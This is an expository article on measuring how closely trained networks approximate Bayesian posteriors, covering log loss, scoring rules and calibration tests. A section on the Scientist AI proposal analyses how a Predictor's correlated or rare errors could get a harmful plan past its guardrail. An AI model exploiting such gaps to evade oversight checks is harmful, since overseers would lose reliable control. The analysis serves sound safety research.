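# Measuring how closely a trained model approximates a Bayesian posterior

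## What it means for a model to approximate a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference revises probabilities in light of data. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it according to how well that hypothesis predicted the data. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. The starting probabilities and the data determine exactly one posterior, but for most problems of realistic size nobody can compute it, because the calculation covers every hypothesis. Machine-learning researchers have therefore trained neural networks to output approximate posterior probabilities directly. Some now propose building safe AI systems around a network that approximates the posterior for statements about the world in general. The case for such a system depends on how closely the network approximates the posterior, and therefore on whether anyone can measure this.

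### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with some probability θ that nobody knows. The prior is the set of probabilities one gives to the hypotheses before seeing any data. Here each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis, and a uniform prior treats all of them as equally plausible. Now flip the coin ten times and get seven heads. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to those flips, which for any particular order of seven heads and three tails is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it totals 1:

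posterior density of θ = 1320 · θ⁷(1 − θ)³

Statisticians write this distribution as Beta(8, 4). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and each head adds one to the first number while each tail adds one to the second. Beta(8, 4) peaks at 0.7 and has a mean of 0.667. It gives a probability of about 11% that the coin favours tails, which seems reasonable after only ten flips.

We can observe the next flip but not θ. The posterior predictive distribution gives the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses with posterior weights. For a coin, the average probability of heads is the posterior mean of θ, so the probability of heads on the eleventh flip is 8/12, or about 0.667. This is slightly below the raw frequency of 0.7 because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one head and one tail to the data.

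The next-flip probability contains less information than the posterior it is computed from. Beta(8, 4) gives 2/3, but so do Beta(2, 1), the posterior after a single head, and Beta(80, 40), the posterior after 79 heads in 118 flips. After one more head, the probability rises to 0.75 for Beta(2, 1) and 0.69 for Beta(8, 4), but stays at about 0.67 for Beta(80, 40).

### How a network comes to output 8/12

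A network can be trained to predict coin flips without being given the counting rule. During training, a computer draws a value of θ from the prior, simulates a run of flips with that θ, and gives the network the flips but never θ itself. The network outputs a probability for the next flip. Its log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, and the computer repeats the process with a new draw of θ.

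*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general version of this procedure, called prior-data fitted networks. It works for any prior from which one can draw simulated datasets. One hides part of each dataset and trains the network to predict the hidden part from the rest. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network takes new data as input and returns a prediction in a single pass. This is a case of in-context learning, in which a trained network adjusts its predictions to examples in its input.

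To see why the procedure leads to Bayesian answers, take all the simulated sequences whose first ten flips contain seven heads. They come from many different coins, a few with θ near 0.3 and far more with θ near 0.7, and the mix of θ among them is exactly Beta(8, 4). So the next flip is heads in 8/12 of these sequences. A network that answers q on all of them has an average loss, in bits, of

−(2/3) log₂ q − (1/3) log₂ (1 − q)

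The loss is lowest at q = 2/3, where it is 0.918 bits. Answering 0.7 raises the loss by 0.004 bits, and answering 0.5 raises it by 0.082 bits.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derived the general result. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the mixture of all the hypotheses under their prior weights, and conditioning that mixture on past data gives the posterior predictive distribution. Müller and colleagues put the same fact in a form that is useful for measurement:

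expected log loss of the network = average KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the network + a constant

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average extra log loss from using the network's probabilities when the posterior predictive's are correct, and it is zero only when the two agree. The constant is the loss of the exact posterior predictive, which remains because even perfect inference cannot predict a coin flip with certainty. This identity also makes it possible to use log loss to measure how closely the network matches the posterior predictive.

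The result applies at the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. To reach it, the network must be flexible enough to represent the exact answer, and training must converge fully, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) makes explicit. Neither condition holds perfectly in practice.

For coins, though, small networks come very close. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one transformer (the network architecture behind current language models) on coins from the uniform prior, and another on coins whose bias was 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. They then tested both on the same sequences from coins with those two biases. An exact calculation showed that knowing the narrower prior should improve performance by 2.290 bits over 256 predictions. The second transformer beat the first by 2.293 bits, so it had learned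 the prior from examples alone.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, examined the posterior underlying a transformer's next-flip probability. They gave a transformer with a uniform training prior a sequence of 5 ones and 27 zeros, for which the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28). They had the network generate many long continuations and recorded the fraction of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of those fractions closely matched Beta(6, 28).

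### Two ways to be wrong

The tests make sense only if we distinguish the trained model Q, the posterior P_n after n observations, and the true distribution P*, which generates the data. This notation comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). For example, after seven heads in ten coin flips, Q might give heads a probability of 0.66, while P_n gives 0.667. If the coin is fair, P* gives 0.5.

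Approximation error is the difference between Q and P_n, in this case 0.007. More training or a larger network can reduce it. The much larger difference between 0.667 and 0.5 comes from having only ten flips, not from the network. More flips will shrink it because the uniform prior includes θ = 0.5 among its hypotheses.

Misspecification is a worse problem, because a fault in the prior or in the assumed data-generating model makes even the exact posterior misleading. Suppose we have the same ten flips of a fair coin, but replace the uniform prior with one in which every coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with both equally likely. Seven heads and three tails favour 0.8 over 0.2 by 256 to 1, so the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.798. A network that outputs 0.798 matches P_n exactly but is badly wrong about the coin. More flips will not help, because the counts of heads and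 tails are rarely equal in a long run of fair flips. Nearly all the posterior weight therefore usually falls on one of the two wrong biases, and the prediction is close to 0.8 or 0.2.

The predictor's extra log loss, relative to someone who knows the coin is fair, approaches 0.32 bits per flip. If the true coin is among the hypotheses, a bound given by Ortega and colleagues shows that the total extra loss is at most minus the logarithm of the true hypothesis's prior probability. With two equally likely coins, that is at most 1 bit for the whole sequence, however long it runs.

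The model of how flips arise can also be wrong. If a machine strictly alternates heads and tails, no value of θ describes the sequence, because the model assumes independent flips. With a uniform prior over θ, the posterior predictive approaches 0.5, even though the next outcome is certain.

Feder and Urbanke deliberately produced this situation in a trained network. They trained transformers on sequences drawn from 64 distinct symbols, in which each symbol stood for a pair of coordinates that changed independently. For the test they shuffled the symbols' labels, which broke the pairing, but the exact Bayesian predictor still assumed it. After 1,024 symbols in the harder of two settings, that predictor's loss was 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true source. The transformer's loss was 2.309 bits higher, so it came within about 0.01 bits of the Bayesian predictor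 even though that predictor was a poor match for the source.

The same change in Q can therefore look like an improvement when Q is checked against real outcomes and a defect when Q is checked against P_n, or the reverse. For the fair coin under the 0.2-or-0.8 prior, a network whose output drifted from 0.798 to 0.6 would forecast the coin better but approximate the posterior less well.

### Distance on which questions?

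Saying that a model is close to the posterior means little without specifying which queries count. For the coin, a query consists of a record of flips and a question about the next one. A network that always outputs 2/3 as the probability of heads is exactly right after seven heads in ten flips, but far off after three heads in ten, when the right answer is 1/3.

An average over queries weights each query by its frequency, which can differ between training and use. A network trained under the 0.2-or-0.8 prior sees five heads in ten flips about 2.6% of the time. If the coins in use are fair, it sees that record about 25% of the time. A mistake on that record therefore counts for roughly nine times as much in use as in the training average, and correcting it during training would have reduced the loss correspondingly little. Müller and colleagues average the KL over data from the prior, so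 a small value does not guarantee a small average over a different mix of queries.

In less artificial problems too, a network can approximate the posterior predictive well on some inputs and poorly on others. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) compares a prior-data fitted network with a Gaussian process, a standard model of an unknown function whose posterior predictive can be computed exactly. On Sacramento house prices, the network's output closely tracked the Gaussian process except in regions with no nearby observations. The paper also reports simulations that varied the number of observations in the input. Networks without a normalisation step in their attention layers failed when that number fell outside the training range, while networks with the step remained stable. A single average over inputs similar to the training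 data would have hidden both the mismatch far from observations and the failures outside the training range.

Aswadi and colleagues found something similar in linear regression. When the inputs were like those in training, the posterior they recovered from the network closely matched the exact one. When the inputs came from a broader distribution, the recovered posterior matched neither of their two candidate posteriors. They do not know whether the network had departed from both candidates or their recovery method was no longer valid.

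The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of queries. Suppose P_n gives some accident a probability of 1 in 1,000 and Q gives it 1 in 100,000. The absolute difference is under 0.001, and the KL divergence is about 0.005 bits. That would count as a very good result in Feder and Urbanke's experiments, but Q's estimate of the risk is 100 times too low. Whether that error is small depends on how the estimate will be used.

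### The Scientist AI proposal

These distinctions matter most when closeness to the posterior is part of a safety argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes such an argument. It proposes Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. A Scientist AI would only explain observations and answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Its training objective would have a single optimal solution, and more computing power would make training more likely to come close to it. Part of the appeal is that a posterior is much easier to specify than human values.

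The 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develops the Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI. The Predictor takes a statement as input and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by LawZero, the research organisation behind the project, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities, but of which words come next in a text.

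The data first go through a process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, which sorts every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. Their example is a Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record as fact that the page makes this claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, which the data never record and the Predictor has to infer.

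The model is then trained to match P_n, the result of conditioning a broad prior over causal models of the world on the whole dataset. The prior might, for example, favour causal models with shorter descriptions. The training objective must be zero when Q equals P_n on every query and positive otherwise, and it must not depend on what happens in the world after someone uses an answer. When the system is in use, a separate layer of code uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of some specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

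Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest when it approximates P_n. They explain the word as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", meaning that the prior, the model class and the data determine the answer, regardless of the effects of giving it. They acknowledge that an honest Predictor can be mistaken, because P_n can rest on a bad prior, a misspecified model or too little data. In this sense, the network that outputs 0.798 for a fair coin is honest. The definition is still useful, because an answer slanted to bring about some result would have to depart from P_n and would therefore count as approximation error. But the safety theorem has the same limitation, since it measures danger by the probabilities in P_n, and the paper leaves open whether P_n would assign appropriate probabilities to the relevant hazards.

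The paper also posits a distribution over the queries that the system will receive in use. It assumes that as training continues, the share of those queries on which Q and P_n differ by more than a shrinking margin falls to zero. The accuracy argument depends heavily on this assumption. The paper uses it to derive a property it calls epistemic caution, which means that cases where Q is confident and P_n is not become vanishingly rare. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, Q would give more than 0.95 and P_n less than 0.9 in such a case. The paper concedes that after any finite amount of training, some rare queries may still get overconfident answers.

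Nobody can yet check the assumption directly. The paper sets out requirements for contextualization but provides no finished algorithm for it, and it describes P_n as an idealised target that is intractable in general. In the coin example, the error is the difference between the network's output and 8/12, but no such reference value is available for the probability of rain in Montreal given every measurement and recorded claim in a vast dataset. Testers have to use other references, such as real outcomes, simulated data with known parameters, or smaller problems with exact answers. A claim that a model is close to its posterior is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure of closeness, the queries tested, and the reference used for comparison.

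## Held-out likelihood

Actual outcomes are the easiest reference to obtain. Testers keep some data out of training, have the model give a probability to each held-out outcome, and average the logarithms of those probabilities. This average is the held-out log-likelihood, and its negative is the average log loss. Computing it doesn't require an exact posterior, so it is a natural first test. How well it measures closeness to P_n depends on where the held-out data come from and which outcomes the model has to predict.

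### Strictly proper scoring rules

A score is useful here only if accurate probabilities get the best average score, and some natural scores fail this condition. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and the penalty for forecasting heads with probability q is the forecast's distance from the outcome, which is 1 − q after heads and q after tails. The expected penalty is 2/3 − q/3, which is lowest at q = 1, so a forecaster does best by claiming that heads is certain. If the penalty is the squared distance instead, its expected value is (2/3)(1 − q)² + (1/3)q², which is lowest at the true probability, q = 2/3.

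A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual probabilities. The squared penalty (the Brier score) and log loss both qualify. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general description of proper rules in 1956, for a finite number of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, extended this description to general outcomes. They show that each strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex function, and that the expected score always splits into the best expected score possible for those outcomes and a divergence. The divergence is zero only when the forecast is correct, and it includes poor calibration along with every other error in the probabilities.

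For log loss the two parts take a few lines to derive. Let p(x) be the true probability of outcome x and q(x) the model's:

expected log loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

= −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

= entropy of the outcomes + KL divergence from p to q

The second line subtracts Σ p(x) ln p(x) and adds it back. The entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), corresponds to the constant in Müller and colleagues' identity, and no model can have a lower expected log loss.

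### The entropy floor

For the coin with seven heads in ten flips, p is the posterior predictive, and the floor is the 0.918 bits from the earlier calculation, or 0.6365 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits each). A network that outputs 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.6391 nats, which is 0.0026 above the floor. The loss alone is not enough to tell that the network is slightly wrong, because a perfect forecast for a coin with a bias of 0.663 has the same expected loss.

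A lower loss on one problem than on another doesn't imply a closer approximation to the posterior, because the lowest achievable loss differs between problems. A network that outputs 0.5 for a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.69, which is the lowest possible. A network that outputs 0.70 for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an expected loss of 0.40, about half of which is avoidable.

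Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons confuse how predictable the events were with how good the forecasts were. Weather forecasters correct for this with skill scores, which run from 0 for a reference forecast, such as the historical average, to 1 for an ideal one, usually perfect foresight. Skill scores don't measure the distance to the posterior either. If the reference forecast is 0.5, the exact answer of 2/3 has an expected skill of 0.08, because even exact inference leaves most of the coin's uncertainty in place. Skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

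The floor cancels when two models are tested on the same data. Log loss and the KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive therefore rank the models identically, as Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) note in *From Predictions to Decisions*. But test data alone provide an estimate only of the log loss. Estimating the KL divergence also requires an estimate of the floor, which is an entropy and can be very hard to estimate, as *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) points out.

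The same paper explains that ranking is easier than measuring because two models' losses on the same outcomes often rise and fall together, so the difference between them can be much less noisy than either loss. For the coin, the difference between the losses for 0.70 and 2/3 averages 0.0026 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.073. It takes about 3,000 independent repetitions for the average to reach two standard errors. If each forecast were scored on a separate set of outcomes, each set would need about 160,000 repetitions.

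A repetition here means drawing a new coin from the prior that shows seven heads in ten flips, then flipping it once more. Only one simulated coin in eleven shows seven heads, so 3,000 repetitions require about 33,000 coins. Flipping a single coin thousands of times would not work, because it would measure that coin's own bias.

A model's loss is much more informative when the lowest achievable expected loss can be computed. In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of coordinates, and the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, their two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source. Eight-layer transformers, with more training, lost only 0.040 more. Log loss alone would have ranked the larger networks first, but the exact Bayesian predictor lost 0.038 more than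 the same baseline, which shows that the larger networks had almost nothing left to gain. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing lost 0.124 more, which suggests that the smaller networks had made little use of the pairing.

### Several outcomes at once

Because different posteriors can give the same probability for the next flip, a one-step test can miss a wrong posterior. Longer runs of flips separate Beta(8, 4) from complete certainty that θ is 2/3:

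| Outcome | Beta(8, 4) | θ = 2/3 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Next flip is heads | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Next two flips are heads | 0.462 | 0.444 |
| Next ten flips are heads | 0.055 | 0.017 |

A first head raises the probability of a second under Beta(8, 4) but not under certainty that the probability of heads is 2/3, so the two assign different probabilities to sequences of flips. If the test covers only the eleventh flip, they get the same log loss however many times it is repeated. If it covers pairs of flips, the log loss under certainty is 0.003 nats higher, and for runs of ten it is about 0.1 nats higher.

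Wen and colleagues give a more extreme example. One forecaster believes that each flip of a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. They agree about the next flip, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

The difference can change decisions. In another of their examples, a system recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types, and it succeeds if the user likes at least one. Two films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the user, and two others each have a 50% chance. A system that chooses by individual probabilities recommends the first pair, and there is a more than 10% chance that the user likes neither. The other two films appeal to opposite types, so recommending both is almost certain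 to succeed.

Longer joint predictions also bring the test closer to comparing the posteriors directly. Wen and colleagues show that, as the number of outcomes grows, the KL divergence between the exact and approximate joint predictions converges to the divergence between the two posteriors over the unknown process. This result requires technical conditions that certainty about θ violates, in which case the divergence between the joint predictions keeps growing. Aswadi and colleagues relied on a similar link when they recovered a network's belief about θ from long continuations.

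When a model predicts a sequence step by step, seeing each outcome before predicting the next, its log losses add up to the joint log loss of the whole sequence, so a joint test takes no extra work. More recent work on transformers routinely uses this fact. For instance, Feder and Urbanke's comparison of the two coin priors added up 256 successive predictions, so a network that failed to update would have scored worse. A test made of unrelated single questions would not detect that failure. The Predictor in Scientist AI accepts a context with each query, so testers could ask for the probability of a second head given a first, but they would have to include such questions deliberately.

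### Higher likelihood with a worse posterior

So far the coins have come from the prior, which makes p the posterior predictive, but real held-out data come from P*. The derivation still holds, except that it gives the divergence from P* to Q, and P_n no longer appears. A model can then improve its held-out likelihood by moving away from its posterior, as in the earlier fair-coin example.

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, constructed simple cases in which a worse approximation to the posterior has a higher test likelihood. In the first, they drew 100 points around a straight line, with noise that grew along the line, and fitted a model that assumed constant and smaller noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They widened a very accurate approximation to this posterior in steps. Each step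 took it further from the exact posterior, yet the likelihood on 10,000 test points went up. The version with the highest likelihood had an interval from −0.29 to 1.99, so anyone relying on it could not have told whether the slope was positive.

Misspecification explains the result. The model assumed too little noise, so predictions from its exact posterior were too narrow for the data. The noise level was fixed, but extra uncertainty about the slope and intercept also widens the predictions, so overstating that uncertainty partly made up for the noise error. The held-out likelihood reflected only the combined effect of the two errors.

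In their second case, the approximation was too wide without being deliberately widened. They fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve and approximated the posterior with SWAG, an existing method that fits a Gaussian to the parameter values an optimiser passes through. They tried five values of SWAG's learning rate, which the user must set and might choose by held-out likelihood. The value with the highest held-out likelihood gave the worst approximation. Its interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact interval ran from −1.96 to −1.79.

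The problem can occur even when the model is correct. In a third case, the assumed form of the data was right but there were only ten observations, and some widened approximations still beat the exact posterior by more than the sampling error. With so little data, the exact posterior predictive can be far from P*, and a wider distribution can put more weight near the true parameters. This doesn't contradict the optimality of exact inference, which holds on average over parameters drawn from the prior, because Deshpande and colleagues had fixed one particular line. Feder and Urbanke also note that a transformer can beat the exact Bayesian predictor when the test fixes some of the source's parameters.

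With a correct model and enough data, P_n converges to P* and the conflict should disappear. Deshpande and colleagues answer that essentially every real analysis uses a misspecified model, and that someone with no remaining uncertainty about the parameters has little reason to compute a posterior. They object to using held-out likelihood to decide which approximation is closest to the posterior, though they accept that it may be a compelling choice for measuring forecasts.

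Scientist AI's safety argument depends on how closely the Predictor approximates P_n. If developers chose between two trained Predictors by their log loss on real events, they could pick the one that forecasts better but approximates P_n less closely. Testing on data simulated from the prior, as in the coin example, would avoid this problem, but nobody has a working simulator for a broad prior over causal models of the world.

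### Rare errors under a small average

Even with ideal test data, a Predictor can have a low average error and still give a few very bad answers. Suppose it matches P_n on 9,999 queries out of 10,000, and on the remaining one it outputs 0.001 where P_n is 0.5. The KL divergence on that query is 2.76 nats, but it adds only about 0.0003 to the average. A Predictor that output 0.512 instead of 0.5 on every query would have about the same average error. Most people would regard that second Predictor's errors as harmless, but the first Predictor's single error could be disastrous if the query is whether releasing some answer will lead to serious harm.

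The error is also hard to find. A random test of 5,000 queries has a 61% chance of containing no bad queries. Even if testers knew P_n on every query and compared losses query by query, they would need about 100,000 queries for the difference to reach two standard errors, and the evidence of the error would come from only about ten of them.

Wen and colleagues proved that a small average KL limits the expected reward lost by acting on the approximate probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most √(2 × KL), or about 0.024 for an average KL of 0.0003 nats. This bound applies to the loss averaged over queries. For the bad query alone, the same formula gives 2.35, which guarantees nothing because the reward cannot fall by more than 1.

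Testers who know which queries matter can include more of them in the test set. If one test query in 100 were of the bad kind, the error would add 0.028 nats to the average and be much easier to detect. Bengio and colleagues similarly require that queries about the specified harm carry non-negligible weight in training. This helps with the kinds of dangerous query that someone has anticipated, provided that the errors are not confined to a small subset of those queries.

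Their main reply is that the harms they have in mind require more than an isolated mistake. The Predictor would have to make many errors that fit together, or very large ones, for the guardrail to keep approving the steps of a harmful plan. They call a Predictor dangerous if, under P_n, using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with giving no answers.

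The argument then groups Predictors into loss bands, within which the training objective has nearly the same value. Random initialisation defines a distribution over Predictors before training. The largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under that distribution is R_shell. Training may increase the fraction within a band, and C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so. At every step of training,

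probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

This follows from the definitions by simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because the training objective contains no signal about the effects of answers in the world, so training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors. They expect R_shell to be small because a Predictor can have a given total error in a vast number of ways, very few of which support the same harmful plan.

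Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This number is so small because it is calculated as if the errors were independent. The paper presents it only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. A Predictor that misunderstood how vulnerable people respond to a certain kind of encouragement could make all 10,000 errors because of that one misunderstanding. If 1% of Predictors shared it, the fraction would be 1%, and the average loss need not look unusual. The paper acknowledges in its appendix a related weakness, that harmful errors can be much less rare if they lie along directions in which the loss barely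 changes and which contain a large share of the band's Predictors. The argument does not cover honest but uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, and that nobody has formally established a small R_shell for a specific scenario. To challenge the claim that R_shell is small, they propose training many Predictors from independent starting points and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many would refute the claim. Even if the search found none, they say, certifying the claim would still require structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling from the loss bands.

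## Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for each probability q, the events it gives probability q happen a fraction q of the time. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen. Testers can check this without knowing the entropy floor, which they would need to interpret the model's log loss.

### Calibration and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score, the average squared penalty, into parts. Group the forecasts by value, and let w be the share of forecasts in a group, q their value, f the frequency of the event in that group, and f̄ its frequency overall. Then, summing over groups,

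Brier score = Σ w(q − f)² − Σ w(f − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄)

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second is the resolution, which is large when the forecasts sort cases into groups with very different event frequencies. The last term depends only on the events.

When each coin's bias is drawn from the uniform prior, all three terms are easy to compute for the eleventh flip. Every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely in the first ten flips, so the posterior predictive probability of heads, q, is equally likely to be 1/12, 2/12, ..., 11/12. Its expected Brier score is the average of q(1 − q) over those values, about 0.181.

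| Forecast for the eleventh flip | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 if the tenth flip was heads, otherwise 1/3 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.222 |
| Fraction of heads in ten flips | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.183 |
| Posterior predictive after ten flips | 0 | 0.069 | 0.181 |
| The coin's true θ | 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

Four of these five forecasters are perfectly calibrated and differ only in how much information about the coin they use. The exact posterior predictive is always calibrated on data drawn from the prior, so a network that fails a calibration test on such data must have some approximation error. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a forecaster far from the posterior predictive can be better calibrated than one close to it. Always answering 0.5 gives no calibration error, although it misses the posterior predictive by about 0.26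 (root mean square). The raw fraction of heads misses by only 0.05 but fails the test, because it gives heads a probability of 0 after ten tails, when the correct probability is 1/12.

### Dawid's theorem and its limits

Even the exact posterior can be miscalibrated on real outcomes. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves calibration only under the forecaster's own probability distribution, which real outcomes may not follow. The theorem concerns a forecaster who has a joint distribution over a whole sequence of events, sees each outcome before forecasting the next, and always gives the conditional probability. Suppose a rule selects some of the events using only information available before each outcome, such as "every flip on which the forecast was near 0.8". If the rule keeps selecting events forever, then under the forecaster's distribution, the difference between the average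 forecast and the observed frequency on those events goes to zero with probability 1.

The guarantee holds under the forecaster's own distribution, which may be wrong. A forecaster whose prior allows only 0.2 or 0.8 for the probability of heads is certain of being calibrated in the long run. But if the coin is fair, the forecasts soon settle near 0.2 or 0.8, while heads comes up half the time. Dawid saw this as a difficulty for Bayesian theory, because the forecaster assigns probability zero to miscalibration that can occur. Miscalibration on real events could therefore come from Q or from P_n, and a calibration test alone cannot distinguish the two.

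### Passing without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can also become calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a randomised forecasting rule can achieve this in the long run on every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses to make it fail. The forecaster must see each outcome before making the next forecast. The adversary may know the rule and the whole history, but must choose each outcome before seeing the current random draw. A deterministic rule lacks this guarantee because the adversary could produce heads whenever the forecast probability of heads is below 0.5 and tails otherwise.

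Foster later published a simple rule of this kind. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and records how often the event followed each one. The rule uses no other information about the coin. If some value closely matches its record, the forecaster chooses that value. Otherwise every value has been either too low or too high. Since 0 can only have been too low and 1 only too high, some value that has been too low must be next to one that has been too high. The forecaster picks between those two at random, with odds that stop the accumulated errors from growing as fast as the number of forecasts, whichever outcome follows. A finer scale reduces the remaining error.

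Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, showed that an ignorant forecaster can also pass tests other than calibration. Suppose a tester announces a test that ends after a fixed number of outcomes, and that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the data. Then an ignorant forecaster has a randomised strategy that also passes at least 95% of the time, on any sequence. The proof treats the test as a game against nature. If the forecaster knew the mixture of processes generating the data, it could pass by reporting the probabilities the mixture implies. A minimax theorem then guarantees a single randomised strategy that works for every mixture.

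The theorem depends on the phrase "whatever process generates the data". A tester who draws coins from a known prior doesn't need a test that accepts every possible process, and can compare the network's answer with 8/12. The theorem also doesn't cover ranking two forecasters by their scores on the same events, because each forecaster's result then depends on the other forecaster too.

These results matter even if no trained network follows Foster's rule, because they show that a forecaster can have a good calibration record while knowing nothing about the individual events. Ordinary recalibration also improves calibration without adding knowledge of individual events, though on a smaller scale. One common method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by one constant and adds another, with both constants fitted to questions whose answers are known. Kevin Murphy (2026),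 in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, applied a version of it to language models that search the web before forecasting. His accuracy index gives 50 for always answering 0.5 and 100 for perfect foresight. Before recalibration, a simple agent built on Kimi K2.5 trailed the same agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 12 points, and afterwards by about 5. Recalibration made Kimi's probabilities much more useful without adding evidence about any particular question.

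### Estimating calibration error

Few forecasters repeat exactly the same probability often enough for anyone to check it. Testers therefore sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast in the bin − frequency of the event in the bin|

Murphy's calibration term squares the gap between forecasts and observed frequencies in each bin, and ECE uses its absolute value. An ECE of 0.05 means that the gap averages 5 percentage points across bins.

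Measured ECE tends to be too high in small samples, because chance differences between forecast and frequency count as errors whatever their sign. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 300 questions spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE will average about 0.06, and even with 3,000 questions about 0.02. Measured ECE can also be too low, because errors within a bin cancel. Suppose half the forecasts in the 0.6-to-0.7 bin are 0.62 and come true 72% of the time, while the other half are 0.68 and come true 58% of the time. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins would reveal these errors but increase the noise.

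The ECE can depend heavily on where the bin edges fall. For example, suppose half the coins in a collection always land heads and half always land tails, and a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.501 for the first kind and 0.499 for the second. The ECE is 0.499 if there is a bin edge at 0.5, but zero if a single bin covers 0.45 to 0.55.

Bins with equal numbers of forecasts reduce some of the noise, and some estimators subtract the error expected by chance. SmoothECE replaces the bins with an average over neighbouring forecasts, using weights that decline smoothly with distance. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses SmoothECE for language models. It also proves that a model is calibrated in its top answer exactly when no adjustment from a certain family, based on its confidence in that answer, would lower its log loss. This suggests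 that one can also check calibration by fitting a recalibration curve on half the test data and measuring how much it lowers the log loss on the other half.

### Calibration within groups

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 is miscalibrated on the sequences with nine heads, where the next flip is heads 10/12 of the time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter requirement, multicalibration, in 2018. It requires a forecaster to be approximately calibrated within every group in a specified collection of input groups, which may overlap. If the groups are the eleven possible head counts, only the posterior predictive is exactly calibrated within every group on coins from the prior. A forecaster that uses only the tenth flip fails this test, although it passes the ordinary calibration test.

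Testing calibration within groups requires only the inputs, the model's forecasts and the outcomes, but each group needs enough cases, and a query in natural language may occur only once. If the groups were fine enough that a language model calibrated on all of them had to match the posterior, most would contain no data. In practice, the test therefore covers only groups that testers can name or an algorithm can search. Recalibration has the same difficulty. Kevin Murphy found that using one Platt curve for all questions could pull good extreme forecasts too far towards the middle for sources whose questions usually resolve the same way, so his system fits a separate offset for each source.

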